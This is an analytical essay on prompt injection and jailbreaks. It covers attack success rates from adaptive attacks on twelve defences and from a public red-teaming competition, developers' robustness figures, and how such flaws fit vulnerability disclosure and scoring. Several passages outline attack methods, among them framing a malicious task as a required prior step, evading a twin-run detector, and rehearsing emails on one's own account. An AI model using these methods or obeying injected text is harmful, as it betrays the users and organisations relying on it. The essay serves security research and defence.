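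The remaining objection is that future designs may separate instructions from data. David C cites two papers from 2025 in support of constraining what the system can do. The first, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH, is about mitigating prompt injection through design, and the later one, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, sets out different architectures for different situations. Constraining the system leaves the model itself as easy to confuse as before. A more radical design would change the model, for example by giving every token a label of its origin that no text could imitate.

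Such a label would reliably tell the model who wrote what, but the model would still have to use the stranger's text. It has to draw on an email's content to summarise it, and the user may want the agent to act on a sentence in the email such as "please reply by Friday". Whether the agent should do so depends on what the sentence means and what the user asked for. A database avoids this problem because it compares a surname letter by letter without needing to understand it. A design that reliably prevented outside text from working as commands would refute the claim that prompt injection is unfixable, at least for agents that use tools. It would not stop a candidate from getting an undeserved score with a misleading CV, which can also deceive human recruiters.

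## How often attacks succeed, in tests and in use

Researchers usually measure only whether an attack works, not whether the attacker gains anything from exploiting the weakness. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack does what the attacker wanted. Published rates for AI systems range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model. Much of this variation comes from differences in how hard the attacker tried and what the testers counted as an attempt.

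### The record of image classifiers

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented the history of defences for image classifiers to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. He showed them a picture of a cat that a leading classifier labelled correctly with 88% confidence, but labelled as guacamole with 99% confidence after a change too small to notice. By his count, researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years. He repeatedly published papers showing that other researchers' defences did not work.

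Carlini played a recording of himself breaking a defence that had recently appeared at a top computer security conference. Its classifier got 92% of ordinary test images right. Its developers had tested it with the usual attack, which changes an image in the direction that should increase the model's error. Under this attack, accuracy instead rose to about 100% on the sample Carlini used. He reasoned that the opposite direction should make the model worse. He changed a single character in the code and accuracy fell to 5%, because the defence had not removed the adversarial examples but had only made the test search for them in the wrong direction.

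The best defences did better than this. Their accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images seemed to be climbing steadily in 2020, but it levelled off over the next four years. Carlini conceded that the field may have chosen too hard a problem, since it assumes an attacker with complete access to the model who can alter any pixel. He also said that making a model mistake a cat for guacamole is not a real threat and that no one is going to do it. This history strongly suggests that researchers overrate their own defences, but it gives no evidence that anyone has lost money or data.

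Image defences are easy to check because testers can use gradients to find the small pixel changes most likely to defeat them. Carlini said he could find out within two days whether one worked. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. He thought this might make language models easier to defend, but that nobody knew how to check whether a defence for them had succeeded.

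### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers often test a language model defence against a fixed list of old attacks or a general attack program not designed for that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, presented at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argue that such tests are misleading. They attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using a lot of computing power and methods that adapted to each defence.

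Their attacks all repeat one cycle. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better texts. One version further trains a language model to write the texts, rewarding it for those that work. Another keeps the most successful texts and has a language model produce variations on them. A third uses gradients, as attacks on image models do, and was less reliable. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

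Most of the defences had originally come with reported success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks gave very different results.

| What the defence does | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
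| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not forget it. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% against this defence and Spotlighting when they used a standard list of old attacks. Their search then found texts that presented the malicious task as a step the model had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop these attacks, because the model treats the malicious task as part of that request. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96% on the same set of agent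 tasks when only the attacker changed.

MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a dummy request to summarise the material. If the model takes the same actions both times, the material must be causing them, and MELON raises an alarm. The attacker did not at first know this method, but its search still found texts that took effect only in the run with the user's request. Given full knowledge of the method, the attacker quickly learned to write texts that had different effects in the two runs.

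Some of the successes were trivial. In the StruQ test, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The team also used different tests for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is the best of the twelve. More importantly, the team assumed an adversary with large computing resources and, in the tests of detectors, let the attacker see the detector's confidence score. A stranger who sends one email to somebody else's agent and never sees a reply is in a much weaker position. The team say they wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken, and did not study how hard it was.

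The results are hard to dismiss on those grounds because the human competitors, who had limited information and feedback, still produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. On a subset of scenarios where the team compared the two, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the people collectively succeeded in all of them. Only one of the hundreds of competitors had to succeed for a scenario to count, but a company that puts an agent on the internet also faces all its attackers together.

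The conclusion is also limited by the choice of defences, since all twelve depend on a model's ability to resist or recognise hostile text. They did not include the system design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed for preventing prompt injection, in a paper that five members of the team co-wrote. The results count heavily against defences that make a model harder to fool, but have no direct bearing on those that limit what a fooled model can do. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

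### A public competition

The largest set of attempted attacks comes from a competition that the company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies. Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated situations. In one situation, the agent handled medical records and the attacker tried to get it to disclose another patient's. Successful attacks were rewarded from a prize fund of $171,800. Automated judges decided which attacks had succeeded, and government experts heard appeals.

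The competitors made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. Zou and colleagues prefer the success rate per session, which was 12.7%, because a person might try many times in one conversation. At least one attack succeeded against every model for each kind of forbidden behaviour it was tested on.

Success rates differed widely by method of attack. When competitors typed to the agent directly, 5.7% of sessions succeeded. When they planted text in material that the agent read, 27.1% succeeded, and 36.8% did when the goal was to make the agent carry out a forbidden action. For an agent that reads email and webpages, planted text is also harder to avoid than a hostile user.

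Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the 44 behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke close to 100% for most models. These figures don't show how often a newly written attack would succeed, because the researchers had picked attacks that were known to work. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to beat the weaker ones as well, so an adversary can develop an attack on one company's model and use it on another's.

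### Whether more capable models are harder to attack

These weaknesses can persist even as models get better at everything else. Go is a good test of this because Go programs are far stronger than any human and always face an opponent trying to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, not by playing Go well. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo unaided.

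*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports three attempts to repair the flaw: training the program on positions of the dangerous type, running repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the kind of neural network it used. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which should make a Go program easier to defend than an agent that reads email. But the researchers could train the attacking program against its victim for as long as they liked, which few adversaries can do unnoticed with a commercial service.

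In language models, too, capability is a poor guide to vulnerability. Zou and colleagues found that more capable models were slightly less vulnerable on average, but with many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Reasoning for longer made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to attack and barely helped o3-mini.

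Tests from 2026 suggest that a model's resistance to attack depends heavily on how much work its developer puts into it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests by the research nonprofit FAR.AI on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a capable Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every plainly worded harmful request in areas such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 99.6% and 100% of the time. One had circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged. Reusing it took about 15 minutes, and the most laborious of the three took about two and a half hours. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding.

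*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compares four leading models by the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the fields tested, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that an attacker using their tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI says that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. A hundredfold difference between rival products of the same generation is hard to explain by capability, and FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every class of attack that worked.

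### The newest figures from developers

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 5 on a set of prompt injections from Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded on 0.2% of single attempts, and on 2.0% of targets within 15 attempts. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, another case of a model becoming more capable but not much safer.

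In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that its next model, Astra, resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own test, up from 96.23%. Successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. But OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra as well as to test it, so the model was tested against much the same attacker it had been trained against. An outside test by Gray Swan found a smaller but still large improvement, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

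Anthropic and OpenAI used different sets of attacks, so the scores of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra do not mean that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Gray Swan supplied the attacks for both, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's. OpenAI's set contained 1,810 attacks, while Anthropic's contained 1,130 in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

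These are also collections of previously written attacks, the type of test that Nasr and colleagues warn against. Gray Swan's previous benchmark, built from the 2025 competition, shows how quickly such a collection becomes outdated. Nearly every model failed it in 2025. About a year later, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, single attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time, and the rate stayed near zero after a hundred attempts. TechFeed reports that Anthropic then dropped the benchmark because Claude models were already close to a perfect score on it. Some of that progress is surely real, but a fixed list of attacks can't show how much of it would hold up against 500 people writing new ones to win a prize.

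The rate also depends on where the model works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. VentureBeat also reports that an adaptive attack tool succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. The higher rate for the newer model may reflect a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern as in the competition, with attacks through tools and outside content succeeding more often than those typed into the chat.

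The most encouraging figure is for browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if 2.3% of all such situations were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain none of them about one time in twenty (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). The result therefore fits any true rate from zero to about 2%, but this range assumes that attackers choose situations at random, which real attackers don't do.

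### A low rate over many attempts

An adversary who can try again will care less about the success rate of one attempt than about the chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, this gives an adversary a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, 18% in 100 and 86% in 1,000. The chance reaches 50% after about 350 attempts. The same rate may be negligible for a user who meets one hostile webpage a year, but it matters more for a company whose agents read thousands of strangers' messages a day.

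Developers' own figures contradict the formula's assumption that earlier failures have no bearing on the next attempt. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The table compares such measurements with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

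| Model and setting | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's set | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's success rate, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of all targets are immune and each attempt on the other half has a 10% chance of success. The average success rate is then 5%, and the formula predicts that 100 attempts on each target will break more than 99% of them. But the attacker will have broken almost all of the vulnerable half by then and none of the immune half, so the true figure is about 50%.

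Attempts can also be near-copies of each other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against a small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then attacked both versions with methods not used in the training. The version trained on the larger collection did worse. At its weakest, it was hijacked on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. Once a trick worked, both tools had tended to reuse it with different wording. Forty tasks is a small test, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. A vendor that claims its system survived thousands of attacks may therefore have tested it against only a few distinct techniques.

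Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An adversary who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the chance of success rises. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a test in which one language model attacks another, reads its answers and changes its approach. When they counted only the attacker's first attempt, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. The researchers whom Help Net Security describes found a similar pattern with their own improved defence. Ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts in a standard test, while attackers who kept rewriting their texts for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

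The assumption that attempts are independent is least accurate when one attack goes to many people. If 100,000 people use the same agent and an email has a 0.2% chance of working, independent attempts would fool about 200 agents. But all the agents run the same model, so an email that works on one will probably work on a large share of them, and most emails will work on none. The adversary can open an account and test emails on it before sending any to victims. Finding one that works may take hundreds of failed attempts, none of which need reach a victim or raise an alarm. For a widely used product, the success rate per attempt therefore mainly affects how long the adversary needs to prepare.

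### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the famous cases are demonstrations. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is stronger evidence than a developer's own test, such as the resignation letter, because it was in a product that companies were using. But researchers found it, and Microsoft said that it had affected no customers. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days (Constantin 2026, *AI agent security*). Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the memory that some agents keep between sessions. These were also demonstrations, and nobody lost any data.

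Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for planting instructions where AI agents would read them. They presumably expect to use or sell these tools, but a tool still in development has no victims yet. The phishing campaign that Barracuda described did target real inboxes, but Barracuda's account doesn't give enough information to tell how often the hidden text had any effect or what the senders gained.

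The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop. This was prompt injection in actual use, by a large company with a commercial motive rather than a criminal group. The case shows that the company thought the technique worth using against other people's agents, but it doesn't establish how many agents complied or whether anyone suffered a loss.

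Jailbreaks are harder to count, because a user who succeeds has no reason to report it and the developer may never know. FAR.AI says that people have already used models to help plan terrorist attacks, design explosive devices and develop ways of breaking into computers. This is weaker evidence of jailbreaks than of misuse, because a model may fail to recognise a question as harmful and answer it without anyone having attacked its restrictions.

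Security companies say that attackers are not yet widely using some techniques. One is memory poisoning, which plants a false fact or instruction in an assistant's memory so that the assistant acts on it in a later conversation. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the demonstrations come mainly from researchers and that attackers are not using the technique broadly. His assessment carries some weight because a security company would usually gain more by making a threat sound urgent.

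### Whether real attackers need any of this

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry, raised the general doubt before prompt injection became prominent. It compared academic papers on adversarial machine learning with what companies saw in practice. Many attacks in the papers calculate a gradient, which is the full set of the slopes described earlier, but the attackers whom companies met used simple tactics. People who ran phishing websites, for instance, got past detectors by crudely changing a page's appearance, such as by altering a company's logo. Practitioners had therefore given defences against the academic attacks a low priority, and Apruzzese and colleagues thought researchers should give more attention to what an attack costs and what the attacker gets for it.

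This is a strong argument against reading laboratory success rates as forecasts of harm. An attacker who wants a company's files can try a stolen password or a convincing phone call, and will target the company's AI system only if that is easier or gets them further. The tests described above don't compare these options. A system with a 100% attack success rate in tests may still never be attacked in use if it protects nothing valuable or if there is an easier way in.

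The argument has less force against the claim that AI systems are exploitable, because the phishing sites did defeat learned detectors with simple tactics. Language models are stronger evidence for that claim, since attacking them has become simple. Real attackers may never compute gradients, but the methods they prefer are now among the most effective. The jailbreak that worked every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed only a text from social media, with no mathematics or access to the weights. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, people writing attacks by hand outdid the automated search.

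Few losses have been documented, perhaps because agents with enough authority to be worth attacking are recent and criminals still make money from established methods. That could change as companies give agents access to more mailboxes, files and payments, even if the models' weaknesses stay the same. Victims may also be missing the attacks. Kasabji points out that a poisoned memory may leave no malware, stolen password or compromised account for ordinary security tools to find, and that the assistant may act on it weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. A company investigating a strange payment by then might well blame an AI error.

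## How AI security differs from cybersecurity

Advocates of a separate AI security field claim that established cybersecurity methods are not enough for AI systems. In cybersecurity's routine for handling flaws, whoever discovers one reports it privately to the software vendor. The flaw gets an identifier for reference and a severity score to help people judge its urgency. The vendor writes a patch, and customers install it and check that it is in place. One way to test the advocates' claim is to follow the same data loss through this routine twice, first with a coding error as the cause and then with a learned model.

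### One leak with two causes

Suppose a vendor sells software to online shops, which run it on their own computers. The software includes a page where customers can track an order by typing in its number. The programmer forgot to make the page check who is asking, so anyone who types in another customer's order number sees that customer's name, address and phone number.

Now suppose the page is fine but the software also includes a chatbot. The vendor trained the chatbot's language model on old support conversations, and the model memorised some of them. Anyone who asks the right question can get it to repeat the same customer's name, address and phone number.

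| Step | Coding error | Memorised data |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher changes an order number and sees a stranger's details | A researcher asks many questions until an answer contains a stranger's details |
| Private report | The order number is enough to reproduce the flaw | The vendor needs the question, the model version and the settings, and may still get a different answer |
| Identifier and score | A catalogue entry and a score of 7.5 out of 10 | Specialists disagree about whether it should have an entry, and the score depends on how they treat an attack that works only sometimes |
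| Patch | One added check | Retraining without the details, or a filter that stops some leaks |
| Checking the patch | The version number and a simple test | The version number shows which model is installed, and repeated attacks estimate how often it leaks |

Anyone who can read the order page's code can find the missing check and know that every order is exposed. The model has no such line of code. Its weaknesses come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*), which makes it hard to test everything a user might type. The researcher also has to rule out that the model made the details up, because language models invent plausible names and addresses. Only someone with access to the shop's records can tell an invented customer from a real one.

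This matters when the researcher reports the leak. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. It found no public reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Whether a vendor accepted a weakness depended heavily on its category, though the numbers are small. Vendors accepted unauthorised access to data all nine times they listed it, jailbreaks three times out of 11, and hallucinations (a model's inventions) once out of seven. A memorised address could fall under any of these three headings, and a vendor that mistakes it for a hallucination may close the report.

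The researcher may also not know whose flaw it is, because if the vendor built its chatbot on another company's model, the memorised text could come from either company's training data. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Developers told them they need the model's version, its mode and the product through which the user reached it, but most forms identify the model only by name. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw, so a careful researcher has to fill in a separate form for each company.

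They think AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software. They have built a common reporting form, so they have a reason to stress the problem, and they have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. But most of the problems they describe are administrative. Developers could agree on a form and share reports without any advance in machine learning, so this part of the evidence shows that the routine is immature for AI but is little help in judging whether it can work.

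### Identifiers and scores

Most publicly known software flaws get an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, argues that flaws in models should almost never get a CVE identifier. Its criteria are whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether an identifier would help users fix that particular model or would only repeat that all models have the problem.

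By this test, NVIDIA does not count memorised training data as a flaw in the model, because the model is turning inputs into outputs as designed. It places the fault with an application that lets people query the model without limits or fails to filter its answers. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query passed on by a badly written website. It makes one exception, for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned, because users can identify and replace a specific backdoored file.

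The reasoning works well for weaknesses that all models share, such as adversarial examples, but poorly for the chatbot. Its leak is specific to one model, which the vendor trained on those conversations, and an identifier would tell the shops which version to stop using. The comparison with a database is also imperfect. A database can check whether a user may see each record, and an administrator can delete a record. Once the details are in a model's weights, nobody can set permissions for one customer's details or delete them as they would a database row. NVIDIA lists differential privacy among the remedies that belong to the surrounding system, but developers usually apply it while training the model, by adding noise so that no single record has much influence on the weights.

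The people who run the catalogue lean towards NVIDIA's side. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide on when flaws in AI products should get identifiers, and the working group behind it stressed that most issues arise in applications, not in the models. MITRE's separate catalogue of weakness types has included prompt injection since 2024. *CWE 1427* classes it as a form of command injection, a long-established type of software flaw, but notes that the model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. The established remedy for command injection doesn't work for prompt injection.

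Severity is also harder to score for a chatbot, because the usual method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), has no field for how often an attack succeeds. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, the order page scores 7.5 because anyone can attack it over the internet without a password, the attack is simple, and it exposes confidential data but changes nothing. Suppose the chatbot repeats the customer's address on one attempt in fifty. A scorer would give this flaw the same 7.5 if they considered the attack simple, since the attacker can just ask again, but 5.9 if they considered it complex, since success depends partly on luck.

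OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, has developed AIVSS, a scoring method for AI agents. It starts from the CVSS score and adjusts it for ten factors that make an agent riskier. This may help show why the same flaw is worse in an agent that can send money than in one that can only talk. But the method still needs that starting score, so it doesn't settle how to score the chatbot itself.

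Vendors don't agree on how serious these flaws are either. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes that offer public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for them as for other flaws, nine generally paid more, and four paid less.

### Patching and checking

The programmer can repair the order page by adding one check, and the page otherwise works as before. The vendor can repair the chatbot by removing customers' details from the old conversations and training again. A model can't memorise details that aren't in its training data, so this fixes the leak completely. It is also fairly cheap if the vendor only fine-tuned an existing model on the conversations, because it can go back to that model and repeat only the fine-tuning. But if the details were in the enormous amount of text used in the first stage of training, the vendor has to repeat the whole process, which it can't do if the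 model belongs to another company. Musser and colleagues add that retraining for security may make a model worse at its normal work.

A filter that blocks any answer containing a phone number is much cheaper, but an attacker can ask for the digits as words. The vendor could also train the model to refuse questions about customers, but attackers would then look for a jailbreak. Memorised data is one of the easier cases because the vendor knows what to remove, whereas removing specific records would not solve prompt injection.

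Shops can tell from the version number whether they have installed the repaired order page. They can also compare the file's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the one the vendor published. Both checks also work on a file of model weights, but they show only which model is installed. If the vendor removed the details from the training data and retrained the model, its records of that data give the shops good reason to believe the leak is gone. If the vendor relied on a filter or trained the model to refuse, the shops have to keep testing the chatbot with attacks, and even then they can only estimate how often it still leaks.

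### Four differences proposed in 2022

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes four ways in which weaknesses in machine learning tend to differ from those in ordinary software. It was written some months before ChatGPT appeared, so most of its examples concern systems that recognise images, faces or speech.

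Lohn and Hoffman expected patches to be partial and costly. In a competition to make image classifiers resistant to adversarial examples, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and it needed additional training on over a billion images. The same types of alteration still fooled such systems more than half the time. They also mention a bug that OpenAI noticed in GPT-3, one of its early language models, but decided was not serious enough to justify retraining the model at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

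Patches are still partial, since even the most resistant models fail against some prompt injections. It is now less certain that patches will reduce performance, because Anthropic and OpenAI have reported large reductions in successful prompt injections for models that were also more capable than their predecessors. Developers also replace models so often that they can include a security improvement in training they would have done anyway. This lowers the extra cost of a fix, but customers may have to wait for the next model to get it.

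Lohn and Hoffman also expected many systems to stay vulnerable. They call such systems inherently vulnerable, meaning only that a known weakness stays unfixed. They argue that fixes are expensive and incomplete, and that protecting against one attack can make another easier. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier for them to make a tank appear where there is none. The best decision may then be to ignore an available patch.

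They compare the users of such systems to Britain's National Health Service, which suffered badly in the 2017 WannaCry attack because it still relied on Windows XP, an old system for which no patch was available. They also worry about secrecy. The British government's policy is not to disclose flaws in "vulnerable-by-design" software, on the grounds that fixing one flaw brings no security benefit. If governments applied this reasoning to AI, people might never learn what risks they were taking.

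This expectation has held up well, and vendors now say much the same in their policies. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that security issues in models are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google as saying that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Both companies were explaining why they don't pay for certain reports, so they had an interest in calling these problems unfixable, but the technical evidence largely supports their claim.

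The idea that flaws can be specific to one user's model holds less often today. Lohn and Hoffman had in mind products such as a phone that adapts to its owner's face, where an image that fools one phone might not fool another. Now millions of people use the same few language models, and Zou and colleagues found that attacks often work on models from several companies. Longpre and colleagues treat such universal flaws as one of the main reasons for sharing reports. Users' systems still differ in what surrounds the model, such as stored memories, connected accounts and a company's own instructions. Flaws can also still be specific to models that customers fine-tune. For example, if each shop trained the chatbot on its own conversations, each chatbot would leak different people's addresses.

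The claim that demonstration attacks are unreliable has changed the most. Lohn and Hoffman describe a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from an image recognition system. The pattern fails if the system recognises the launcher in a single frame, perhaps because light hits it from an unexpected angle. Lohn and Hoffman argued that published attacks on machine learning often showed only that an attack was possible, whereas attacks on ordinary software had to work at least under favourable conditions.

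Attacks on language models often meet that higher standard. The jailbreak from social media that FAR.AI tried on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked almost every time without changes. Piao and colleagues mention a flaw, since patched, in the programming assistant Cursor that let an attacker use prompt injection to run any code. Other attacks remain unreliable, especially against well-defended models, and Meta excludes results that "cannot consistently be reproduced" from its reward programme. The small number of documented losses still fits Lohn and Hoffman's related observation that these attacks had caused less real-world disruption than laboratory results suggested.

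Their recommendation that researchers publish more working attacks depended on this claim. They argued that security teams needed the attacks for testing and that criminals could do little with them. A working jailbreak is now often text that anyone can copy. Security teams need these texts even more than before, since they have few other ways to check a model, but publishing one also gives it to attackers.

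### Who has to deal with an unfixed flaw

Lohn and Hoffman reason that if vendors can't fix their systems, more responsibility will fall on users and their security teams. For example, a phone's owner has to decide whether to turn off face recognition and which data are too sensitive to keep on the phone. Lohn and Hoffman therefore recommend that researchers who find a flaw tell both the vendor and its users.

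This applies to the chatbot that runs on the shops' own computers. It applies even more to models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall or update the copies. A company that uses such a model has to add its own safeguards, and attackers can study their own copy for as long as they like.

But many people use models that run on the developer's computers, where the developer can change the weights, add a filter, watch for attacks and close an attacker's account. A change reaches every customer at once, without a patch to install, so some repairs can be faster than in ordinary software. Customers can't inspect the weights or retrain the model, and may not know when the developer has changed it. Responsibility for the model's own behaviour has therefore moved towards the developer. The customer still decides which mailboxes, files and payments an agent can reach,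 and this choice largely determines how much damage a successful attack can do.

Responsibility is least clear when a company builds a product on someone else's model. The trade publication SC Media interprets 2024 guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA as making prompt injection and several related threats a concern for those who deploy AI systems as well as for model providers. Yet companies that build on others' models seem less prepared than model providers, about half of which mention AI weaknesses in their disclosure policies. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either forward reports to the model's developer or state which models they use, so that researchers know whom to contact.

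American law gives little guidance on this question. Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that courts almost never rule clearly on who is liable for security failings, even in ordinary software. The main American law against hacking depends largely on whether someone gained unauthorised access to a computer, and a person who types a question into a public chatbot already has all the access they need. Musser and colleagues nevertheless advised against a new law on attacking AI systems, partly because it could easily cover too much and because other laws probably already prohibit malicious attacks.

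### The case for ordinary security engineering

A security engineer could accept nearly all of this and still see no need for a new discipline, partly because much of what an attacker can reach in an AI product is ordinary software. A chatbot has a web page, a login system, a database and a lot of code connecting them, and CSET points out that AI systems are just as likely as other software to have ordinary flaws. Cisco reports that the catalogue of weakness types now includes AI products among its examples of SQL injection, code injection and path traversal (tricking a program into opening files it should not). Some attacks described as attacks on models are also attacks on ordinary software. For example, NVIDIA describes files of model weights containing hidden code that runs when a program loads the file. This attack doesn't depend on how the model behaves, and the remedy is a safer file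 format.

The engineer can also argue that the cause of a leak matters less than the leak. Piao and colleagues describe this view without fully endorsing it. On this view, if a command exposes customers' data, the vendor should treat it as a vulnerability and pay for the report, whether the command was written for a database or a language model. AI is new mostly because people expect more of it. Many people expect a language model to refuse to write abusive or false text, for example, though they don't expect a spell checker to refuse to correct the spelling in it. Piao and colleagues think most vendors take this view, because 82% have no policy specific to AI. This is weak evidence, since a vendor that had never thought about the question would have no such policy either.

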